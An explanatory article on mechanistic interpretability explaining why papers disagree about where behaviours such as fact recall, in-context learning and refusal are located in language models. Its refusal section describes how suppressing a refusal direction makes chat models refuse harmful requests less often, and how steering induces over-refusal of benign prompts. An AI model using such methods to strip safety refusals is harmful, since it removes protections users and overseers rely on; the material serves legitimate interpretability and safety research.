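# Why interpretability papers disagree about where behaviors are located in neural networks

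## What it means to locate a behavior in a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Most of this research now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. In much of it, researchers pick a behavior, such as refusing a dangerous request, recalling that the Colosseum is in Rome, or lying, and look for the part of the network that produces it. They then publish a localization claim, a statement that a specific part of the network carries, causes or controls the behavior.

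Claims about where a behavior is located in a network often conflict. One team traces a behavior to a few components in the middle layers, while another finds the same behavior elsewhere or spread across most of the model. Errors may explain some of these conflicts, but the location a study reports also depends on choices that every such study has to make and on what the researchers mean by "where".

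### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

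The model looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. The stream then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the last token of "The Colosseum is in" computes a relevance score for that token and every earlier one, takes a mix of information from those positions weighted by the scores, and adds the result to the stream at the last token. Next comes the layer's MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), its feed-forward part, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the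 stream. For any one position, then:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. "Rome" might have a probability of 0.9, with the probabilities of all other tokens adding up to 0.1.

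Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum with one term for each head and each MLP, plus the original token vector. The last matrix is linear, so the logit for "Rome" splits the same way. Localization looks feasible in large part because researchers can then ask how much each component contributed to the answer. The sum is an approximation, because transformers also rescale the stream before each block, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that the additive picture leaves this rescaling out. Any later component can also use what an earlier one adds, so a head with a tiny term of its own may still matter a great deal through the heads and MLPs that depend on it.

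### What counts as a place

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organizes the field by the kind of unit researchers search over, because the unit largely determines what they can find. The table lists the main candidates, with counts for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that has been a standard test subject.

| Place | What it is | Candidates in GPT-2 small | Main weakness |
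|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The whole residual stream at one depth, often at one token position | 12 per position | Mixes everything the model has computed so far |
| Attention head | A unit that moves information between positions | 144 | Usually does several jobs; other heads may compensate when it fails |
| MLP neuron | A single number inside an MLP, after the nonlinear step | 36,864 | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
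| Direction | A weighted combination of many numbers in an activation vector | Infinitely many | Depends on the method and data used to find it |
| SAE feature | A direction from a learned dictionary | Roughly 12,000 to 98,000 per layer at common dictionary sizes | The dictionary only approximates the activations |

Whole layers are easy to search but can be nearly useless for locating a behavior. Replacing a layer's output at every position with its output from a different prompt makes the model give the other prompt's answer, whichever layer is chosen, because everything above that layer depends on it. Studies of layers therefore usually change one token position at a time, so "layer 15 at the word Colosseum" and "layer 15 at the last word" count as different locations.

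A network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This is called superposition. Each neuron then takes part in many concepts, and a behavior that looks scattered across thousands of neurons may lie along one direction. The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations on one set of prompts and subtract the average on a contrasting set, which gives a difference-in-means direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a chosen contrast. It is a second model that learns to approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the usual dictionary size at 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream. They also warn that small approximation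 errors can build up as the computation continues, so a claim about SAE features is partly a claim about the dictionary.

Even when papers use the same word, they can mean different things by it. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for numbers inside the MLP after the nonlinear step, while Mueller and colleagues use it for any single coordinate of an activation vector. Two papers can therefore both report "refusal neurons" but use the term for different kinds of object.

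### A localization study, choice by choice

A researcher who wants to find where a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome must first define what counts as recalling it. Completing one fixed sentence is a much narrower behavior than answering correctly under every phrasing, and it may well involve less of the network.

Then she needs a number to track, which could be the probability of "Rome", the difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", or whether "Rome" is the model's top prediction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

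Where a researcher locates a behavior depends on her prompts, since most methods detect only what differs between the prompts she contrasts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" isolates the parts that deal with the landmark. Comparing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation isolates the parts that deal with language, and may miss the parts that recall the fact, because both versions need them. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" isolates the parts that determine which attribute the model retrieves. The location also depends on the model she chooses, since a model of another family or size may do the same task in a different place.

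Now she can look inside, and she has roughly two options. She can read information out with a probe, a classifier that she trains on the model's activations to predict some property, for instance which city the prompt is about. Or she can intervene, changing something inside the model to see what happens to the output:

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input.
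- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.
- Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to push the behavior one way.

A probe takes little compute and doesn't change the model. But Zhang and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows only that a classifier can extract the information, which the model may not use. Interventions give stronger evidence of a causal role, but they take more compute and can push the network into states it would never reach on its own.

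Probes and interventions both give each component a score. A probe's score is usually its accuracy, and an intervention's is the indirect effect, which is the value of the chosen measure in the normal run minus its value after the intervention. Researchers then have to choose which components to include, such as the ten best heads, everything above a threshold, or as many components as it takes to reproduce most of the behavior. There is no natural cutoff. Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components than 90% with 10%, which is reasonable, but the two cutoffs would select different sets of components from the same network. If the selection includes the connections between components, the result is a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as a sparse part of the model's computational graph that is responsible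 for a given behavior. Researchers judge circuits largely by their faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full model does.

The last step is to label the representation, which is easy to get wrong even when the earlier steps succeed. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a search in three language models for a representation of whether a piece of arithmetic is correct. The search found a small subspace (a bundle of directions) that could steer wrong answers towards right ones, so "arithmetic truth" seemed a reasonable label. But on fresh examples, a probe trained to read the true answer from that subspace did no better than chance, while a probe trained to read the model's own prediction was perfect. The subspace encoded the answer the model was about to give, so the label was wrong.

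### Patching with numbers

Activation patching comes up so often in these disputes that it is worth doing once by hand. The numbers here are invented.

On the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90. On the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", it gives "Rome" 0.10. The researcher saves the activations from the clean run. She then runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one place, say the output of the layer 6 MLP at the landmark's last token, she overwrites the activation with the saved one and lets the rest of the model carry on from there. "Rome" now gets 0.50. The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

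(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.5

So the patch recovers half the gap, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the clean answer. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position to produce the heat maps common in interpretability papers.

The scores in a sweep need not add up to 1, because one component may pass its information through another, and the same information then raises both scores. Another component might score 0.8 in the same sweep as layer 6, so layer 6's score does not show that it holds half of the fact.

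The result also depends on the direction of copying. Here the researcher copied clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. She could also copy corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for keeping it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a thought experiment to show that, with the same network, prompts and measure, one procedure can find two important components while the other finds none. Suppose the answer requires both component A and component B. Restoring only one achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, but breaking either one ruins the answer, so only a search by breaking finds them. If A and B are instead backups for each other, restoring either one recovers the answer, but breaking only one changes nothing because the other still works, so only a search by restoring finds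 them.

### Three meanings of "where"

These choices depend on what it means to locate a behavior. "The behavior is in layer 15" can mean three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Representational localization means that researchers can read information about the behavior from a restricted part of the network, usually with a probe. Causal localization means that intervening on that part's activations changes the behavior. Editable localization means that changing that part's weights changes the behavior, preferably without disturbing much else.

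An imaginary model shows how these can point to different places. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 writes "Rome" into the stream at the word "Colosseum", and a head in layer 15 copies it to the last word, where the model produces the answer. If no later layer erases it, a probe at "Colosseum" will find "Rome" in every layer from 5 to the top. Yet above layer 15, replacing the vector at "Colosseum" has no effect on the answer, because the head has already copied "Rome" to the last word. Disabling the head in layer 15 removes the answer, so the head passes the causal test. But its weights contain nothing about Rome. It copies whatever city is present, and changing its weights would damage the answers for every other landmark as well. An engineer could also change the answer by training the MLP in layer 10 to write a strong "Paris" whenever "Colosseum" comes up, even though that MLP never stored the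 original fact or helped produce the original answer.

Something like the first of these splits occurs in real models. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, play both sides of 28 conversations between characters at four levels of research expertise. They then looked for where the model represents its conversation partner's expertise. Probes were most accurate at layer 8, at 0.79 against a chance level of 0.25, and fell to near chance by layer 40. For the causal test, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise and patched the difference from one into the other. They scored each patch with the same fraction as above, using a probe at the last layer as the measure. The patch closed 0.01 of the gap at layer 8 and more than 0.90 from layer 40 on.

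The result at layer 8 is more informative because late patches have a built-in advantage. Adding the full difference turns one conversation's vector into the other's, so a patch right next to the point of measurement is bound to score close to 1. The measure is also a little strange, since it relies on a probe for expertise in layers where such probes barely beat guessing. However, Okamoto and Sarti also compared final-layer activations directly, without a probe, and the effect of patching rose over much the same layers. They tested only one model, on a small set of conversations that the model itself wrote, and they present the work as an initial demonstration.

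Part of a network can also have a strong causal effect on a behavior when probes can barely read the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the positions covering the objects strongly influenced the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them had no effect. A researcher who used probes to decide where to intervene would have picked the wrong layer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared a language model's representations of demographic groups with real survey data. A type of attribute that the model represented poorly had the clearest causal pathway, while the type it represented most faithfully had no single-layer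 pathway that remained significant after statistical correction.

Many of the best-known disputes involve both these different meanings and the practical choices described above. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction governs refusal, which layers represent truth, and whether the layers that causal tracing (a form of patching) identifies for a fact are the right ones to edit. They also disagree about whether in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is located at any one position. Safety work already depends on the answers, because a monitor for deception or an edit that removes dangerous knowledge has to target a specific part of the network. A monitor trained on information that the model never uses could miss the behavior it is meant to detect.

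## In-context learning and the choice of measure

In-context learning lets a capable language model complete "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late" without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads, a type of attention head, might account for most of this ability. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed induction heads from a range of models and found that the larger models could still learn from examples almost as well if another type, function vector heads, stayed in place. Much of the contradiction arises because the two teams measured different quantities under the name "in-context learning".

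### Two types of head

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later repeats "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the head attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the probability of "Dursley". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head.

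Researchers look for induction heads using random tokens, where knowledge of language is no help. They feed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and compute for each head:

induction score = average over *i* of the attention from the second copy of token *i* to the first copy of token *i* + 1

Yin and Steinhardt used this score, which has a maximum of 1 and measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required the head's output to raise the logit of the token it attends to, and in their larger models they saw a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit. The two papers therefore define "induction heads" slightly differently.

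A function vector head carries a compact encoding of the task itself, such as "give the opposite", to the position where the model has to answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found these heads by activation patching. They ran a model on prompts with correct demonstrations and averaged each head's output for each task. Then they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and ran the model on these uninformative prompts while replacing one head's output with its saved average:

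function vector score = P(correct answer) on the shuffled prompt with the average patched in − P(correct answer) on the shuffled prompt alone

If, hypothetically, patching a head raised the probability of "late" from 0.20 to 0.35, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt. They averaged these scores over prompts and tasks.

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the best-scoring heads. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Todd and colleagues built one from ten heads for each of six tasks and added it to the residual stream on prompts with no demonstrations. On questions the model could answer when given demonstrations, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. They noticed that these heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, much as induction heads would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

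### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" had two meanings. It could mean few-shot learning, where a model does a specific task after seeing a handful of demonstrations, or it could mean that a model predicts text better the more of it there is to go on. They chose the second because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, and conceded that it fails to isolate specific behaviors. Their measure, which Yin and Steinhardt later renamed the token-loss difference, is (with the sign flipped so that higher is better):

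token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, in the same narrow window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models showed neither change. When the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, a one-layer model made the jump too. Judging by ablations, induction heads seemed to produce nearly all of the difference in small models without MLPs.

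"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that its evidence is much weaker for large models. It reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. Its summary table grades the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models. The paper also names a possible confound. The jump in in-context learning during training might happen when a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

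The evidence linking induction heads to few-shot learning came from examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test but also matched words across English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "March snake: 0", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines from the right category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads help with few-shot tasks, but they don't show how much.

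An early sign that the measure was also incomplete was that, after the jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Few-shot ability usually improves a good deal with size, so a measure that stays flat is unlikely to track it closely. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which a measure starting at token 50 can't capture.

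### Removing one type while keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 45 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. For the ablation experiments, they used 26 of the tasks to identify function vector heads and the other 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

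They first checked whether induction heads and function vector heads were different heads. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores were still correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score. This creates a confound, because if removing the top induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, the cause may be that some of those heads also contribute to function vectors.

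The first round of ablations removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, in order of score, by replacing each head's output with its average (using zeros gave similar results). Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most. Removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did, and the gap between the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads narrowed as more heads were removed. The two sets of heads also overlapped more as they grew.

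So they repeated the experiment, this time skipping any head in the top 2% for function vector score when removing induction heads, and any head in the top 2% for induction score when removing function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it badly.

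The token-loss difference, measured on 10,000 texts with the same exclusions, gave a different ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads. This is somewhat at odds with Olsson and colleagues' ablation results on the same measure, which were clearest in small models. However, the two teams used different models, and only Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads that scored high as both types from removal, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

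Exclusion at 2% is a rough control because it leaves in heads that rank just below the cutoff, so the "pure" induction heads still had some function vector behavior. That would tend to exaggerate the importance of induction heads for few-shot accuracy, which makes the finding that their effect is small more convincing. The reverse problem is harder to dismiss, because the function vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed could still have fairly high induction scores, and induction-like attention may therefore be part of how those heads work.

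Each score also resembles one of the measures. Researchers pick function vector heads for their ability to raise the right answer on few-shot prompts, and few-shot accuracy tests nearly the same thing on new tasks. They pick induction heads on repeated text, and repetition strongly affects the token-loss difference. Some of the split was therefore predictable from the definitions. It is more surprising that induction heads mattered so little for few-shot accuracy once the overlap between the two sets of heads was removed.

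Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work reached a different conclusion, and they rank the choice of measure first. Olsson and colleagues had studied the token-loss difference, and others took the result to be about few-shot learning. The second reason is the correlation between induction heads and function vector heads. Some earlier ablation studies did measure few-shot accuracy and still found that induction heads mattered, probably because they had also removed function vector heads. The third is model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and much of the early work used small models. Yin and Steinhardt don't quantify this ranking, and the reasons apply to different papers, since a change of measure can't explain a conflict with a study that also used few-shot accuracy.

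### Why the two measures come apart

Part of the explanation is that the token-loss difference cancels out anything that affects the loss equally at the 50th and 500th tokens. Suppose removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both positions. Prediction gets much worse, but the difference doesn't change. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.1 nats at token 50 and 0.4 nats at token 500, the difference falls by 0.3 nats.

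Those numbers are invented, but Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained three models in the 3-billion-parameter class on the same data: a standard one, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one that runs a block of layers twice. Using ablation with exclusion, they found that the damage from removing function vector heads appeared early in a text and then mostly leveled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing, which makes sense because a longer text contains more earlier passages to copy from.

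As in the original study, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. But on both measures, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. The claim that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning may therefore be too strong for some architectures.

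Repetition is the other part of the explanation. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models. One was trained normally, and the other got no training signal from tokens that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7% of the data. The second model was much worse at repeating random sequences. Dropping the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on this ability, so the loss of training data did not cause the decline.

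They then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require generating an answer rather than copying one. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the one with copying suppressed. In some of these tasks, the right answer can still appear among the demonstrations by chance. With prompts that excluded the right answer from the demonstrations, the normal model's accuracy fell to 15.1%, while that of the model with copying suppressed rose to 22.1%.

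The token-loss difference improved suddenly in the normal model but worsened over training in the other. A researcher tracking only this measure would have concluded that the second model was failing to learn in context. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Accuracy was low overall, and the main comparison used only one training run per model, though two more runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

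Şahin and colleagues' experiment also provides evidence about how the two types of head are related. In Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads form at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out with high induction scores that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculated that induction is a step toward the more complex mechanism. Function vector heads still developed when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying, so a full set of strong induction heads probably isn't required. But weaker induction heads survived, so the experiment can't rule out that a few are needed.

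### What counts as induction, and as few-shot learning

Agreeing on few-shot accuracy as the measure would not end the dispute, because "induction" is ambiguous too. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B short sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and had it complete a new one. They found heads, which they called symbolic induction heads, that predict which role comes next ("the first item again"). Later heads then look up the token. Across the model's heads, the score for symbolic induction correlated at only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score but at 0.82 with the function vector score. The researchers concluded that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same.

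If that is right, the 2022 hypothesis was also partly right. Olsson and colleagues proposed that abstract pattern completion drives in-context learning, and function vector heads may perform that completion. But the assumption that the heads responsible are the ones that copy random tokens seems wrong.

A correlation between scores doesn't show that a function vector can replace symbolic induction heads, so Wessel (2026) tested this directly in Gemma 2-2B in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Adding a function vector to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, the vector worked just as well on ABB but reached only 65% on ABA, so it replaced those heads fully for ABB but only partly for ABA. One limitation is that Wessel built the vector from 29 heads chosen by their effect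 on this task, not by their function vector score.

Few-shot learning covers several behaviors as well. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The correct label always appears in the prompt, and the model has to find it and copy it. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads compare the class of the new sentence with the class of each demonstration and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao describe them as induction heads that match on a class. Antonym tasks need a different mechanism, because the answer usually isn't in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied another task, off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the demonstrations is one too high. Removing six heads cut accuracy on this task from 86% to zero, and the model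 gave the ordinary sum every time.

Even a single accuracy figure can combine two abilities, recognizing the set of possible labels and choosing the right label for a given input. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separated the two and found that ordinary induction heads were closely associated with recognizing labels. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% of heads for recognizing labels but only the top 50% for choosing between them.

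Before locating in-context learning, a researcher has to decide which tasks count, whether the answer may appear in the prompt, and how to measure success. Yin and Steinhardt's results are consistent with the claim that removing induction heads eliminates most of the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens in small attention-only models. Shortening that claim to "induction heads drive in-context learning" extends it to few-shot learning in larger models, where their ablations count heavily against it.

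## Refusal and the choice of prompts

Chat models refuse requests for many reasons. A model may decline to write a threatening letter because the letter would cause harm, to transcribe a recording because it can't hear, or to answer "Can you fix it?" because it doesn't know what "it" is. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal. Later papers report several directions, or families of directions, some of them at different token positions. These papers mostly use the same measure, the share of responses that are refusals. They differ more in the prompts they contrast, which explains much of the disagreement.

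### The single direction

Arditi and colleagues took the difference between a chat model's mean activations on small sets of harmful and harmless instructions, at one layer and token position. Adding this difference-in-means direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them refuse harmful ones less often. The result held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

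This is good evidence that one direction can be enough to control refusal. Other directions might also control it, and the result doesn't show what this one represents. The two sets of prompts differ in at least two ways, since the harmful ones describe something dangerous and the model refuses them. Subtracting the averages mixes these differences together.

### Cones and independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions without a contrast between prompts. They defined a refusal direction by its effects. For example, adding more of it should steadily raise the probability of refusal. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent until it had those effects, with a penalty for side effects on harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the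 resulting directions induced refusal more effectively than difference-in-means directions.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone contains every direction that can be built from a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

The basis vectors are at right angles to each other, so a cone with two of them is a quarter of a plane. If they point north and east, the cone also includes every direction in between. The researchers found cones with several dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, so there are infinitely many directions that control refusal.

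Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if intervening on one doesn't affect the model's representation along the other, including in later layers. Several refusal directions passed, which is harder to reconcile with a single mechanism than the cones are. However, the team trained its directions to reproduce responses it had generated with the difference-in-means direction. The search therefore found other ways to produce that direction's effects, and may have missed other ways a model refuses.

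### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat model's template adds a few tokens to the prompt after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

They used the mistakes that models make to separate harmfulness from refusal. First they located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the mistakes fell closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it had refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt the pattern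 reversed, and activations clustered by whether the model refused. The difference in means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues put its cosine with the refusal direction at only about 0.1. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

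"No" can be an answer to the test question, but models also use the word to refuse. A commenter on the forum version of the paper pointed out that a model that says "No" here has answered the question rather than declined to. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction may work by triggering words associated with refusal. They thought it an open question whether models represent declining to answer as a concept. The experiment therefore supports a distinction between harmfulness and refusal-like output more clearly than one between harmfulness and a decision to refuse.

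The distinction already helps detect harmful prompts. In Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness clusters was 75% accurate on harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to flag unsafe text.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on the OLMo family of open models, similarly found that subcategories of harm have related directions that remain distinct.

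### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, widened the range of prompts well beyond harmful requests. They took eleven categories from four existing datasets:

- Six concern safety or content policy: general safety (from two datasets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice.
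- Two concern the model's limits: tasks it has no means of doing, and questions that treat it as a person.
- Two concern unclear requests: incomplete ones and ones with no determinate answer.
- One concerns over-refusal, using a dataset of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The study computed a difference-in-means direction for each category from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. It used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, all released before 2025. Its detailed geometric analysis uses Gemma's activations at layer 20, on the last token before the response.

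The directions were clearly different. Joad and colleagues describe the typical cosine as 0.4 to 0.6, and the median of their 55 pairs is 0.57. But 11 pairs are below 0.4 and 26 are above 0.6, and the cosines range from −0.06 (over-refusal and incomplete requests) to 0.92 (crime and hate speech). Much of the variation corresponds to the difference between requests that the model won't fulfill and requests that it can't. The directions for the four policy categories from one dataset and the safety category from another have pairwise cosines of 0.73 to 0.92. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are fairly consistent across types of harm, and suggests that the two papers disagree less than their titles imply.

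Joad and colleagues next steered the models toward refusal, using 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group. Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma at high strength raised refusals to 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of benign ones. Results in the other two models were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's rates near 50%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones.

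At a moderate strength, the four directions for limits and unclear requests led Gemma to refuse 38–40% of benign prompts, against 56–82% for the other seven. This gap seems to arise mostly because some directions need more strength to have the same effect. The direction for incomplete requests at strength 100 and the one for professional advice at strength 30 both led Gemma to refuse 98% of harmful prompts, along with 88% and 82% of benign ones, respectively. The directions therefore seem to share roughly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones, but Gemma refused nearly all harmful prompts throughout, so the test could have missed differences between them.

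The directions did change how the model refused. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its nature or abilities. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals cited an unclear request. Most of the safety directions produced mainly ethical or legal objections. This pattern was weaker in Llama, where ethical objections were the most common kind of refusal even with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person.

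Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each category, they ranked an SAE's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on accepted benign ones. They report a core of features that recur in every category and a tail of features specific to a style or subject, such as requests to transcribe audio. The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports that 878 to 893 features are in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories, which can't be right, because some pairs of categories share fewer than 800. Even the lowest overlap between two categories, 731, is far above the 61 expected for two random lists. But few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely separate refused prompts from accepted ones, and this could inflate the overlap.

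Shared features don't always have the same meaning either. GPT-4 labeled one feature as requests with missing input when given prompts from all the datasets, and as malware and doxxing requests when given only prompts about crime.

### How one and many can both be true

Suppose that later layers decide whether to refuse by measuring how far an activation lies to the northeast. Pushing the activation north raises this reading, and so does pushing it east. Each push has about 71% of the effect of an equal push to the northeast, since the effect depends on the angle:

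change in the reading = steering strength × cosine between the steering direction and the direction that the model reads

North and east are at right angles, so a researcher who compared them would correctly report two unrelated refusal directions, while one who varied the strength of each would correctly find that they control the same thing. With more dimensions, more directions can be related in this way. For example, four directions can all be at right angles to one another and each have a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that the model reads.

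This picture accounts for several of the results. Directions with a smaller cosine with the one the model reads would need more strength to have the same effect, as the ones for limits and unclear requests did. The part of a direction that doesn't affect the reading can influence something else, such as the wording of the refusal. Concept cones are also weak evidence against a single control when the test is whether adding a direction causes refusal, because any direction close enough to the one the model reads would pass.

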